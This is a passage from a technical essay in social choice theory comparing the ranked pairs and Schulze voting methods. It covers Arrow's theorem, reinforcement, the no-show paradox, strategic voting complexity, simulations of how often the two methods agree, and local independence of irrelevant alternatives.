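This argument also shows that violations can occur only if at least one of the two profiles, old or new, contains a tied pair or a majority cycle. Otherwise, both methods follow the majority on every pair, so they can reverse two alternatives only if some voter reverses them.

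Giving up the Condorcet conditions would not solve the problem, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that IIA conflicts with much weaker requirements. His theorem covers rules that turn every profile of voters' rankings of three or more alternatives into a transitive ranking, possibly with ties. Any such rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition makes one voter a dictator, meaning that whenever this voter prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.

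The proof uses the same cycle as Condorcet's paradox. Call a group of voters *decisive* if the rule places x above y whenever all its members prefer x to y, for every pair x and y. By the Pareto condition, the whole electorate is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, G and H, and suppose the ballots are:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | x > y > z |
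| H | y > z > x |
| everyone else | z > x > y |

G and H both prefer y to z, so y ranks above z. If x ranks above z, G has prevailed on that pair against all other voters. If not, z ranks at least as high as x, so y ranks above x, and H has prevailed on that pair against all other voters.

A group that prevails on one pair against all the other voters is decisive. Suppose G prevails on x against z. Let G rank x > z > w, and let everyone else rank z above both x and w. Then x ranks above z because of G, and z ranks above w by the Pareto condition, so x ranks above w. The other voters may have ranked x and w either way, so by IIA G's preference alone settles that pair. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, and the same reasoning applies to H. Every decisive group with two or more members therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the split leaves a single decisive voter.

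Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply to the basic Schulze relation, because that relation can't always be arranged in levels, but the argument from majority cycles still applies. Every non-dictatorial ranking rule that satisfies the Pareto condition violates IIA, so the fact that ranked pairs and the Schulze method violate it is no reason to choose such a rule instead.

### Merging two electorates

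Suppose two districts vote on the same alternatives and arrive at the same ranking. *Reinforcement*, also called consistency, requires the rule to return that ranking again when the ballots are counted together. Both methods can violate this. In the following example, a negative number means that the majority goes the other way:

| Margin of | District 1 | District 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
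| a over b | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| c over d | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| b over c | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| d over a | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| a over c | −6 | 14 | 8 |
| b over d | −8 | 12 | 4 |

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both give a > b > c > d in each district, although the Schulze method needs its tie-breaking step to put b above c in District 2. When the two districts vote together, both methods give c > d > a > b. Alternative a, which won both districts, now finishes third, behind d, which came last in both.

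In both districts a majority prefers d to a by a margin of 10, and both methods overrule it because a stronger path leads from a to d. The path is a→b→c→d in District 1, and the paths are a→b→d and a→c→d in District 2. Merging the ballots doubles the margin of d over a to 20, but each of these paths contains a link that was strong in only one district. After the merge none of them has a strength above 14, so neither method can overrule d→a.

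Kemeny's rule, which minimises the total of the overruled margins, avoids this. John Kemeny defined it in 1959 in terms of distance. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, and the rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots. The distances for the merged electorate are the sums of the distances in the two districts, so a ranking that has the smallest total in each district also has the smallest total overall. (In the example, the districts disagree under Kemeny's rule, which gives c > d > a > b in District 1 and a > b > c > d in District 2.)

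Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both reinforcement and their version of the Condorcet condition. They allow a rule to return several tied rankings. Reinforcement requires that if the rule returns any of the same rankings for two districts, it must return exactly those shared rankings for the merged electorate. Their Condorcet condition requires that if a majority prefers x to y, no returned ranking places y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them in a returned ranking where they are adjacent must give another returned ranking.

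Ranked pairs satisfies this Condorcet condition because every alternative in its order beats the one directly below. The version of ranked pairs that follows every tie-break is also neutral, so by the theorem it violates reinforcement. The Schulze method can violate the Condorcet condition. In the earlier 22-voter election with a on the ballot, its order is b > d > a > c, although a majority prefers d to b.

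A stronger result in the same work still covers the Schulze method. Young and Levenglick require only that an alternative that ties with every other one can stand anywhere in the ranking. The Schulze method meets this requirement if we let tied alternatives stand in either order. Only three neutral rules satisfy both this requirement and reinforcement: Kemeny's rule, the rule that reverses Kemeny's rankings, and the rule that always declares every ranking tied.

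An organisation that uses ranked pairs or the Schulze method therefore cannot infer the overall ranking from regional rankings, even when every region agrees, and must add up the pairwise counts instead. It also cannot interpret the result as the ranking closest to the ballots, as it could with Kemeny's method. In return, it gets prudence and protection against clones. With a fixed tie-break, the result can also be computed in polynomial time, which is impossible for the Kemeny winner unless P = NP. This seems a good trade for most elections held in a single count, though a federation whose regions publish their own rankings might reasonably disagree.

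Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement only for complete rankings. If two districts merely agree on the winner, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee that this candidate also wins overall. Take two districts with three candidates:

| Voters | District 1 | Voters | District 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a > b > c | 3 | a > c > b |
| 3 | b > c > a | 2 | c > a > b |
| 3 | c > a > b | | |

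District 1 has a cycle in which c→a is the weakest link, so ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Kemeny's rule all elect a. In District 2, a is the Condorcet winner. But among all 15 voters, c beats both a and b by 8–7. A Condorcet rule that elected b or c in District 1 would have the same problem, because one could choose a different second district to defeat that candidate in the combined vote.

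Young and Levenglick prove this in general. For exactly three candidates, Brandt and colleagues show in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that the paradox affects every Condorcet rule with eight or more voters, but that some refinements of minimax avoid it with seven or fewer.

### The no-show paradox

*Participation* requires that nobody gets a worse winner by voting than by staying home. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams found that the alternative vote violates this condition, and they called the failure the *no-show paradox*. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method violate it too. Here is an election with 11 voters:

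| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a > b > d > c |
| 4 | b > d > c > a |
| 3 | c > a > b > d |
| 2 | d > c > a > b |

Both methods rank the candidates b > d > c > a. Two more people now arrive, who both rank a > b > c > d. Their ballots change the margins as follows:

| Margin of | 11 voters | 13 voters |
|---|---|---|
| b over d | 7 | 9 |
| c over a | 7 | 5 |
| d over c | 5 | 3 |
| a over b | 3 | 5 |
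| b over c | 1 | 3 |
| d over a | 1 | −1 |

The order is now c > a > b > d under both methods, so the two new voters get their third choice, c, as the winner. If they had not voted, their second choice would have won.

The two new voters rank b above c, but their ballots also change the strengths of the paths. Before they voted, the path b→d→c→a had strength 5, which outweighed the majority for a over b. They rank c above d, which reduces this path's strength to 3, and a above b, which raises a's margin over b to 5. As a result, c has a path to b through a with strength 5, while b's strongest path back has strength 3. After only one of them has voted, b and c tie under both methods. However the tie is broken, one of the two voters changes the winner from b to c by turning out.

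Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet rule that elects a single winner can violate participation when there are at least four alternatives and 25 voters. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced the number of voters to 12 and proved that 12 is the minimum.

The proof uses two consequences of participation. Adding a voter whose first choice is already winning cannot change the winner. Removing a voter whose last choice is winning cannot change the winner either, since otherwise that voter would get a better result by not voting.

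Start with ten voters: two with a > b > d > c, two with d > c > a > b, three with b > d > c > a and three with c > a > b > d. If we exchange the names a and d, and also b and c, we get the same profile. It is therefore enough to consider the case in which a or b wins, because the other case is its mirror image. Add two voters with a > b > c > d. By participation the winner is still a or b, and each possibility leads to a contradiction:

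- If a wins, remove two of the b > d > c > a voters and add one with a > c > d > b. Participation requires a to keep winning, but c now beats every other candidate by 6–5.
- If b wins, remove both d > c > a > b voters, which cannot change the winner, and then two of the c > a > b > d voters. The winner must now be b or d.
  - If it is b, add a voter with b > a > d > c. Participation requires b to keep winning, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
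  - If it is d, remove one a > b > c > d voter and add three with d > c > b > a. Participation requires d to keep winning, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

The proof does not depend on how the rule chooses a winner when there is a cycle, so it applies to every Condorcet rule. Replacing ranked pairs or the Schulze method with another Condorcet rule would therefore not prevent violations of participation. Kemeny's rule can violate it with four voters, however its ties are broken, and minimax can do so with seven.

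Brandt and colleagues found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A direct search was infeasible, since even seven voters would have required more than 400 billion variables. They first restricted the search to rules that use only the margins, then used the kinds of ballots in the resulting proof to find a proof that works for all rules. For up to 11 voters and four alternatives, the solver instead produced a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation. A committee could use this rule but would have difficulty explaining it, because it is a table with a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. It picks a minimax winner in 99.8% of them.

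Allowing ties only raises the number of voters at which the paradox becomes unavoidable. That number is 17 if voters judge a set of tied winners by the candidate they like best, and 14 if they judge it by the one they like least. With three alternatives, however, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies participation. Since ranked pairs and the Schulze method pick the same winners as minimax in that case, they also satisfy participation if they break ties in the same way.

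### Strategic ballots

A voter who turns out can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if at least three candidates can win, every deterministic rule that always elects exactly one of them either lets one voter dictate the winner or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting.

In the 21-voter election, two voters are enough to manipulate either method. Ranked pairs elects a, the last choice of the four voters who rank c > d > b > a. If two of them place d, their second choice, above c, then d beats c by 11–10 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so it wins. The Schulze method elects d, the third choice of the two voters who rank b > a > d > c. If both place a, their second choice, above b, the margin of b→a falls from 5 to 1. The strongest path from d to a then has strength 1, compared with 3 from a to d, so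 a wins.

No reasonable voting rule can eliminate such opportunities, so researchers have asked how hard they are to find. By this measure, a method is harder to manipulate if voters who know all the other ballots would still need an impractical amount of computation to choose their own. Parkes and Xia found a clear difference between the two methods in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (2012).

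Under the Schulze method, a single voter can quickly tell whether any ballot would make a favourite, c, the only winner. One ballot changes each margin by one, so it changes the strength of the strongest path between two candidates by at most one. If the other ballots put a rival ahead of c, the rival's strongest path to c is at least 2 stronger than c's strongest path back, so one ballot can at best produce a tie. If the other ballots leave c tied for first place, Schulze proved that one extra ballot can break any such tie, and his proof shows how to construct it. The voter therefore only needs to check whether c is among the winners without their vote.

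A coalition has a harder task, because its aims can conflict. In an example with two manipulators, candidate c can overtake one rival only if both manipulators rank b above d, and another rival only if both rank d above b. Parkes and Xia gave a polynomial-time algorithm for coalitions that want to stop a candidate from being the sole winner. Gaspers and colleagues later extended the earlier result on electing a favourite so that it covers coalitions.

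For ranked pairs with a fixed tie-break, deciding whether a manipulation can succeed is NP-complete. Xia and colleagues showed this for attempts to elect a favourite, even by a single voter, and Parkes and Xia later showed it for attempts to defeat an opponent. One plausible reason for the difference from the Schulze method is that ranked pairs decides links in sequence, so changing one early decision can change many later ones.

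Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, collect these results along with others on different kinds of interference:

| Kind of interference | Schulze method | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest ballots, to elect or defeat a candidate | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Bribing voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |
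| Adding or deleting voters | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding candidates to elect someone | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Adding candidates to defeat someone | open | NP-complete |
| Deleting candidates to elect someone | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Deleting candidates to defeat someone | polynomial | NP-complete |

The last polynomial result for the Schulze method applies when the aim is to keep a candidate from winning or tying for first. It remains open whether the problem is also easy when a tie counts as success. Maushagen and colleagues also found a small counterexample to an earlier proof about deleting candidates to make a chosen candidate win, and repaired the proof.

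Parkes and Xia conclude that ranked pairs deserves consideration for practical use, partly because it resists every kind of interference they studied. But resistance here means only that the interference is NP-complete, which is weak protection because it concerns the hardest cases, and most cases may be easy. Parkes and Xia acknowledge this and cite a result by Xia and Conitzer, covering both methods, that with high probability a coalition can tell from its size alone whether it can elect its favourite.

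The hard cases also arise only with many candidates. With four candidates there are only 24 possible ballots, and a lone voter who knows everyone else's can try them all. Maushagen and colleagues cite a general result that manipulation, bribery and the forms of control studied for both methods are tractable when there are few candidates. Lack of information about other people's ballots probably protects real elections better than computational difficulty does, and it protects both methods equally. The difference in complexity is therefore a poor reason to choose ranked pairs over the Schulze method for an ordinary election.

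### How much the failures matter

Defenders of Condorcet rules reply that a paradox in a constructed example may almost never occur in practice. *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms* (Xia, 2021) tests this claim for participation. Earlier studies usually assumed that every ranking is equally likely, which is true of few real electorates. Xia instead lets an adversary assign each voter a probability distribution over rankings, chosen from a permitted set to make a violation as likely as possible. Each voter's ballot is then drawn independently from that voter's distribution.

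Even against this adversary, the probability that some voter would gain by staying home shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, under mild assumptions and with a fixed number of alternatives. A hundred times as many voters therefore makes this about ten times less likely. This holds for ranked pairs, the Schulze method and several other rules.

Xia also examined 315 real elections from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, and counted how many satisfied each condition:

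| Rule | Elected the Condorcet winner if there was one | No voter would gain by staying home |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Schulze method | 100% | 100% |
| Minimax | 100% | 100% |
| Alternative vote | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Plurality | 96.8% | 100% |
| Borda | 92.4% | 100% |

Neither method violated participation in the test. Borda's rule can never violate participation, but it rejected a Condorcet winner in about 24 of the elections. Xia concludes that failing to elect a Condorcet winner is a bigger concern in realistic settings than the no-show paradox.

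This is good evidence that a single voter has little reason to worry that voting will backfire, but it is weaker evidence about groups. In a large election, one ballot rarely changes the winner, so it rarely changes the winner for the worse. The mathematical result does not show how often a ballot that does change the winner has the wrong effect, or what happens when hundreds of like-minded people decide together whether to vote, as supporters of a party might.

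Some critics would object to the paradox no matter how rare it was. In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a method of allocating parliamentary seats under which extra votes could lose a party seats. It held that the effect was unacceptable even if voters could hardly predict or plan it. The case concerned seats for parties, not the election of a single candidate, but the same objection applies to any rule under which a vote can work against the person who cast it.

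The stronger defence is that avoiding these failures can require a rule to reject a Condorcet winner. As Young and Levenglick recount, any rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and always keeps a winner that two districts agree on when their ballots are combined, must be a points rule, perhaps with further points rules to break ties. Such rules give each candidate a score for each position on a ballot, as plurality and Borda do, and they all sometimes reject a Condorcet winner. With four or more candidates and at least 12 voters, any single-winner rule that satisfies participation must sometimes do so too.

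When a points rule fails to elect a Condorcet winner, more than half the voters prefer that candidate to the one elected. Under ranked pairs or the Schulze method, by contrast, an extra ballot can make the voter who casts it worse off only if there is a majority cycle or a tied pair before or after it is added, because if x is the Condorcet winner without the ballot and y with it, the new voter must prefer y to x. People who think a Condorcet winner should always be elected can reasonably accept a paradox that occurs only in elections with such cycles or ties.

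## When and how often the two rankings differ

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method can elect different winners only when at least two alternatives are immune, which never happens if there is a Condorcet winner. In the 21-voter election, a and d are both immune, and each method elects a different one:

| | Ranked pairs | Schulze method |
|---|---|---|
| Order | a > c > d > b | d > a > c > b |
| Majorities overruled | b→a (5), d→a (1) | b→a (5), c→d (3) |
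| Defeats of the winner | 5 and 1 | 3 |

The ranked pairs order overrules smaller majorities, but the Schulze winner has the milder defeats.

The difference comes from how the methods treat b→a after overruling it. Ranked pairs discards it, so it cannot count against c→d. The Schulze method keeps it in the graph as part of the path d→b→a→c, which outweighs c→d, so a majority that the Schulze order overrules can still help to overrule another one. If we delete b→a, the strongest path from d to c has strength 1, and the Schulze order becomes a > c > d > b, the same as the ranked pairs order.

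### Why the Schulze method usually follows minimax

Minimax, which chooses the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, also elects d. Schulze's second definition of his method applies the idea behind minimax to groups of alternatives as well as single ones, which helps explain why the two rules usually agree.

A group's worst outside defeat is the largest margin by which any candidate outside the group beats a candidate in it. In the 21-voter election, this is 3 for d alone, 5 for a alone, 5 for a and c together, and 7 for b, c and d together. The strength P[x,y] of the strongest path from x to y equals the smallest worst outside defeat of any group that contains y but not x.

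A path from x to y has to enter each such group somewhere, so it cannot be stronger than the group's worst outside defeat. For one group, that defeat is exactly as strong as the best path. This group consists of all the alternatives that x cannot reach by a path stronger than P[x,y]. No link into it can have a margin above P[x,y], because x could then reach a member by a path stronger than P[x,y].

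Let m be the minimax winner, and suppose that all margins are different. No path into m can be stronger than m's worst defeat, so a rival can rank above m only if m's strongest path to that rival is weaker than that defeat. This requires a group that contains the rival but not m, and whose worst defeat by an alternative outside the group is smaller than m's worst defeat. The group must have at least two members, because m has the smallest worst defeat of any single alternative. The Schulze method can depart from minimax only when such a group exists.

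Clones can form such a group. In Tideman's 27-voter example, three clones lose to one another but never to z, the minimax winner, so the Schulze method elects one of the clones. When results are random, well-protected groups become rare as the number of alternatives grows. With 20 alternatives, a single alternative has 19 comparisons with outsiders, but a pair has 36, any of which could be a heavy defeat.

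Ranked pairs is not as closely related to minimax. An alternative with a large defeat can win if accepted links already lead from it to the alternative that beat it. An alternative with only small defeats can lose, as d does, because the procedure has rejected a link on its path to an alternative that beat it.

### An election with four different winners

Schulze constructed an election with 97 voters and six alternatives in which minimax elects c, the Schulze method elects b, ranked pairs elects f and River elects d. The table shows what ranked pairs does with each link and whether the final Schulze order respects it.

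| Link | Margin | Ranked pairs | Schulze order |
|---|---|---|---|
| d→e | 29 | accept | respects |
| f→a | 27 | accept | respects |
| a→e | 25 | accept | respects |
| b→e | 23 | accept | respects |
| e→f | 21 | reject: f→a→e | overrules |
| f→d | 19 | accept | overrules |
| d→b | 17 | accept | overrules |
| b→c | 15 | accept | respects |
| e→c | 13 | accept | respects |
| d→a | 11 | accept | respects |
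| c→a | 9 | reject: a→e→c | overrules |
| a→b | 7 | accept | overrules |
| c→d | 5 | reject: d→b→c | overrules |
| f→b | 3 | accept | overrules |
| c→f | 1 | reject: f→a→e→c | overrules |

The accepted links give the ranked pairs order f > d > a > b > e > c. Rejecting e→f lets f win, because f's only other defeat is by c, with a margin of 1.

The Schulze method elects b, which loses head to head to a, d and f. Its strongest paths compare with those of its rivals as follows:

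| Rival | Path from b | Strength | Path back to b | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b→e→f→a | 21 | a→e→f→d→b | 17 |
| c | b→c | 15 | c→a→e→f→d→b | 9 |
| d | b→e→f→d | 19 | d→b | 17 |
| e | b→e | 23 | e→f→d→b | 17 |
| f | b→e→f | 21 | f→d→b | 17 |

The full Schulze order is b > d > f > a > e > c. The worst defeat of b has strength 17, so no path back to b can be stronger than that. The paths from b to a, d and f all use the link e→f. Ranked pairs rejects this link, and the Schulze order also overrules it by ranking f above e. As in the 21-voter election, the methods differ because only Schulze still uses a majority that has been overruled.

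Of the fifteen majorities, the ranked pairs order overrules four, with margins that total 36, and the Schulze order overrules eight, with margins that total 82. The largest overruled margin is 21 in both orders, and no linear order can make it smaller.

Minimax elects c, whose worst defeat is 15, although both rankings place c last. The other five alternatives form the kind of group that makes the Schulze method differ from minimax, since none of them loses to c by more than 9. The Schulze method elects b, which has the smallest worst defeat among those five. River, a simplified variation of ranked pairs that accepts at most one defeat for each alternative, leaves only d undefeated and so elects it. Ranked pairs elects f. These three winners are the only immune alternatives in this election.

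The four methods very rarely elect four different winners. Schulze also ran a million random tests with six alternatives, and this happened in only 61 of them. It never happened in his tests with four or five alternatives.

### Two sets of simulations

Two series of simulations suggest very different rates of agreement between ranked pairs and the Schulze method. In an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, *Objective Measures of Preferential Ballot Voting Systems*, Wright (2009) simulated elections with 1,001 voters, each equally likely to have any ranking. The number of elections ranged from 50,000 with four candidates to 10,000 with seven.

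In the October 2026 version of his work, Schulze tests the two methods on pairwise results that he generates directly, without ballots. He places all the alternatives on one majority cycle, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. He then chooses the winner of every other pair at random and puts the strengths of all the victories in random order. This is enough to determine the winners under both methods, because they depend only on the order of the margins. He ran a million tests for each number of alternatives.

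The table gives the percentage of elections in which two methods chose the same winner:

| Alternatives | Ranked pairs and Schulze (Wright) | Schulze and minimax (Wright) | Ranked pairs and Schulze (Schulze's tests) | Schulze and minimax (Schulze's tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 86.6 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 96.0 | 99.2 | 81.5 | 93.2 |
| 6 | 93.0 | 99.1 | 75.7 | 92.3 |
| 7 | 90.0 | 98.9 | 70.5 | 91.9 |
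| 10 | – | – | 58.2 | 92.3 |
| 20 | – | – | 37.1 | 95.6 |
| 50 | – | – | 19.8 | 98.4 |
| 100 | – | – | 12.2 | 99.2 |
| 200 | – | – | 7.3 | 99.6 |

Most of the gap between the two series comes from Condorcet winners. According to figures Wright takes from the literature, 82.5% of random elections with four candidates have a Condorcet winner, as do 63.1% of those with seven. Both methods must elect that candidate, so these elections always count as agreement. Without them, the two methods disagree in about 9% of Wright's elections with four candidates and about 27% of those with seven. In Schulze's tests, which exclude Condorcet winners by design, the figures are 13% and 30%.

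Two other differences probably matter less. In some of Wright's elections without a Condorcet winner, the cycle at the top has only three candidates, and both methods then elect the same one. Margins from ballots are also related to one another, because a voter who ranks x first helps x against every rival, whereas Schulze assigns the strengths independently.

In Schulze's tests, the Schulze method and minimax agree least often with eight alternatives, at 91.8%, and increasingly often as the number grows beyond eight. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method keep agreeing less often as alternatives are added, but even with 200 they agree 7.3% of the time, well above the 0.5% expected from two independent random choices. At every size in the table, River agrees with both ranked pairs and the Schulze method more often than those two agree with each other.

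In Wright's elections, ranked pairs is slightly closer to the Kemeny rule than to the Schulze method. It chooses the same winner as Kemeny in 98.6% of elections with four candidates and 91.7% with seven. This fits the scale that Aazami and Bray built from powers of the overruled margins, which includes both ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule.

Neither series estimates how often the methods would disagree in real elections. Wright calls random votes a worst case, partly because they produce so few Condorcet winners. Real voters' shared opinions about which candidates are good and which are similar usually prevent cycles. Schulze's tests are even more extreme because they include only elections in which every alternative is part of a cycle. They show how differently the methods resolve large cycles, but not how often such cycles occur.

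### Agreement on the whole ranking

Both series compare winners, not whole rankings. Wright refers only to the same "result", but another figure in the thesis makes clear that this means the same winner. With four candidates, Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, produces a tie for first place unless there is a Condorcet winner. It agreed with ranked pairs and the Schulze method in 82.6% of Wright's four-candidate elections, almost exactly the share with a Condorcet winner. Agreement on the whole ranking would have been less common, because the three candidates below a Condorcet winner can form a cycle, and Copeland's rule then leaves them tied.

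With four alternatives, we can count the disagreements exactly. Apart from the names, only one pattern of victories puts all four on a single cycle, and its six links can be sorted by margin in 720 ways:

| Result | Number of the 720 cases |
|---|---|
| Same order | 504 |
| Same order, except that the Schulze method leaves the middle two tied | 24 |
| Different winners | 96 |
| Same winner but a different alternative in last place | 96 |

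The winners match in 624 cases, or 86.7%, which is close to the 86.6% in Schulze's tests. The full rankings match in only 504 cases, or 70%. Schulze's tie-breaking procedure raises this to 528, or 73.3%, because it settles the 24 ties the same way ranked pairs does.

We can also use the count to work out how often the two rankings differ in Wright's four-candidate elections. Both methods reverse their rankings when every voter reverses their ballot, and with uniformly random ballots an election is as likely as its reversal. So the methods disagree about last place as often as about first place, in 1.5% of elections. They never disagree about both at once, so their rankings differ in about 3% of elections.

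Neither Wright nor Schulze reports how often the whole rankings match when there are more alternatives. The rankings cannot match more often than the winners do, and they probably match much less often. With five or more alternatives, the two methods can also agree on a Condorcet winner but order the alternatives below it differently, which a comparison of winners would miss.

### Real elections and polls

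The two methods can elect different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) counts such elections in four collections of real votes. Two come from the online polling services CIVS and Stable Voting, and the other two, collected by PrefLib and by Otis, contain political elections with ranked ballots.

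| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Average number of voters | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVS polls | 22,477 | 6,050 (26.9%) | 27 | 9.8 |
| Stable Voting polls | 974 | 205 (21.0%) | 9 | 4.8 |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 1 (0.3%) | 44,578 | 8.9 |
| Otis's records | 458 | 2 (0.4%) | 74,840 | 6.1 |

These political elections lack a Condorcet winner far less often than the simulated ones. With six candidates and random ballots, 31.5% of elections would lack one, compared with fewer than one in 200 of the political elections. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, restricts Otis's records to single-winner elections in the United States with at least three candidates on the ballot. Of the more than 300 that remain, Holliday knows of only two without a Condorcet winner.

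The pattern is different in small polls, which are relevant here because private organisations are the main users of the Schulze method. More than a quarter of the CIVS polls have no Condorcet winner. Some of these may have no cycle at the top, because with so few voters an exact tie between two leading candidates can also prevent anyone from beating all the others.

These percentages are upper limits on how often ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect different winners. The true figures must be lower, because the methods often agree even when there is a cycle, but none of these studies measures them. Ding and colleagues compare two versions of minimax, one that measures victories by margin and one that measures them by the number of votes on the winning side. The two versions elected different winners in 9% of the CIVS polls without a Condorcet winner. They also differed in two council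 elections that had cycles, in Glasgow in 2007 and Minneapolis in 2021. When ballots are incomplete, an organisation therefore has to choose both a method and a way to measure victories.

*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) applied both methods to 307 real elections from PrefLib. It counted ties but did not check whether the two methods chose the same winner. The pattern of ties differed from that in uniformly random profiles, which is further evidence that such profiles are a poor guide to real elections.

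One real vote that Schulze describes does allow a direct comparison. In February 2011, the Pirate Party in Berlin used his method to nominate its top candidate for the city's parliamentary election. There were seven candidates, 106 valid ballots, two exact ties and three majority cycles:

- Magalski→Baum→Mayer→Magalski
- Delius→Höfinghoff→Wittich→Delius
- Delius→Weiss→Höfinghoff→Wittich→Delius

The Schulze order was Magalski, Baum, Mayer, Delius, Weiss, Höfinghoff, Wittich. Ranked pairs would have given the same order, even though every candidate is part of a cycle. Since the Schulze method placed Magalski above Mayer, the path from Magalski to Mayer must be stronger than Mayer's victory over Magalski, so ranked pairs would reject that victory. For the same reason, it would reject Wittich's victory over Delius, which is part of both other cycles. No cycles remain after that, so it would accept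 every other majority.

With very few voters, whether the two methods agree can depend on how ranked pairs breaks ties. MacIver's *An interesting hypothetical election* gives eleven ballots over five numbered candidates and reports that the Kemeny rule elects 4, the Schulze method 2 and ranked pairs 5. The ranked pairs result is wrong, because candidate 2 beats candidate 5 by a margin of 3 and the strongest path back, 5→4→2, has strength 1, so ranked pairs can never place 5 above 2. The links 4→3, 3→5 and 5→4 form a cycle in which every margin is 3. If the tie-break puts 5→4 last, ranked pairs elects 4 and disagrees with the Schulze method. If it puts either of the other two last, ranked pairs elects 2 and the methods agree.

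## The properties that separate the methods

Both methods rank b last in the 21-voter election. If b withdraws, the ranked pairs order of the other three candidates stays the same, but under the Schulze method the winner, d, drops to last place.

### Removing the first or last alternative

Without b, only three links remain: a→c with margin 7, c→d with margin 3 and d→a with margin 1. They form a cycle in which d→a is the weakest link, so both methods now give a > c > d. With b included, ranked pairs gave a > c > d > b and Schulze gave d > a > c > b, so removing b changes the order of the other three only under Schulze.

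*Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* (LIIA) requires that removing the first-placed or last-placed alternative not change the order of the rest. Ranked pairs satisfies this condition but the Schulze method does not, as Electowiki's *Ranked Pairs* also notes.

To see why ranked pairs satisfies LIIA, suppose that all margins are different, and let z be the last alternative in its order. Every accepted link points down the order, so none starts at z, and no path of accepted links between two other alternatives can pass through it. If the procedure rejected a link between two of the others, the path that caused the rejection therefore didn't include z. Without z, the procedure processes the remaining links in the same sequence and makes the same decisions. If z is first, no accepted link ends at z, and the rest of the argument is the same. With equal margins, the result still holds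 if a fixed tie-break keeps the remaining links in their original sequence.

Any run of consecutive alternatives in a ranked pairs order would finish in the same order if they were the only ones running. This is because removing the alternative at either end doesn't change the order of the rest, and we can repeat this until only the run is left.

The argument fails for the Schulze method because its paths can go up the final order as well as down. Candidate d ranks above a because of the path d→b→a, which goes down to b in last place and then back up to a. The final order places a above b even though a majority prefers b to a. Removing b also removes this path.

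Removing the winner can cause the same problem. If all 21 voters reverse their ballots, every link changes direction and the Schulze order becomes b > c > a > d. If b then withdraws, the order becomes d > c > a, so the candidate who was last now wins.

This matters most to groups that use the whole ranking. A group that needs only one winner can usually ignore the ranking once that person has taken office. A hiring committee may need it again if its first choice declines, because it will want to offer the job to the next person on the list. Under ranked pairs, that person would also win a new count without the first choice, but under the Schulze method someone else may win it. In the reversed election, c is next on the list but d would win a new count, so the committee needs a rule for which result to follow.

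LIIA guarantees that the order of the remaining candidates stays the same only when the candidate in first or last place withdraws. If c, the runner-up under ranked pairs, leaves the original election, d beats both remaining candidates, so the order becomes d > b > a and a falls from first to last. An organisation that uses ranked pairs therefore still needs to recount when a candidate who is in the middle of the ranking and part of a majority cycle withdraws.

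### Munger's objection and Schulze's reply

If a ranking reflects merit, one might expect the runner-up to win when the winner does not run. In *Correction to: The best Condorcet-compatible election method*, Munger (2024) quotes this principle from his earlier article in favour of ranked pairs. In that article, he also claimed that the Schulze method violates the principle in the worst possible way, because the runner-up can finish last among the remaining candidates. He withdraws that claim in the correction as an error.

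Schulze proves that the runner-up cannot fall to last place in this way if there are at least three alternatives. Since his order can contain ties, he treats any alternative that ranks below only the winner as a runner-up. His proof has several cases, but a shorter argument works when we measure links by their margins.

Suppose w is the winner, r is the runner-up, and r would be last without w. Every other alternative x would then have a stronger path to r than r has to x. With w present, r's strongest path to x is at least as strong as x's strongest path to r. Removing w can't strengthen any path, so it must weaken r's strongest path to every x.

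If r's largest victory has margin m, no path that starts at r can be stronger than m. If that victory were over some x other than w, the link r→x would be a strongest path from r to x and would survive when w leaves. So r's largest victory must be over w. But w ranks above r, so there is a path from w to r stronger than m. The last link on this path comes from some alternative z, which can't be w because r beats w. So z beats r by more than m, while no path from r to z is stronger than m. So z ranks above r, which contradicts r's position as runner-up.

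Applying the same argument to the reversed ballots shows that the second-to-last alternative can't become the winner when we remove the last one. The order of the remaining alternatives therefore never reverses completely.

Schulze's proof addresses the claim Munger withdrew, but not the principle behind it. In the reversed election, runner-up c does not win when b leaves. The proof also does not guarantee that the winner stays first, since d falls from first to last in the original election when b leaves.

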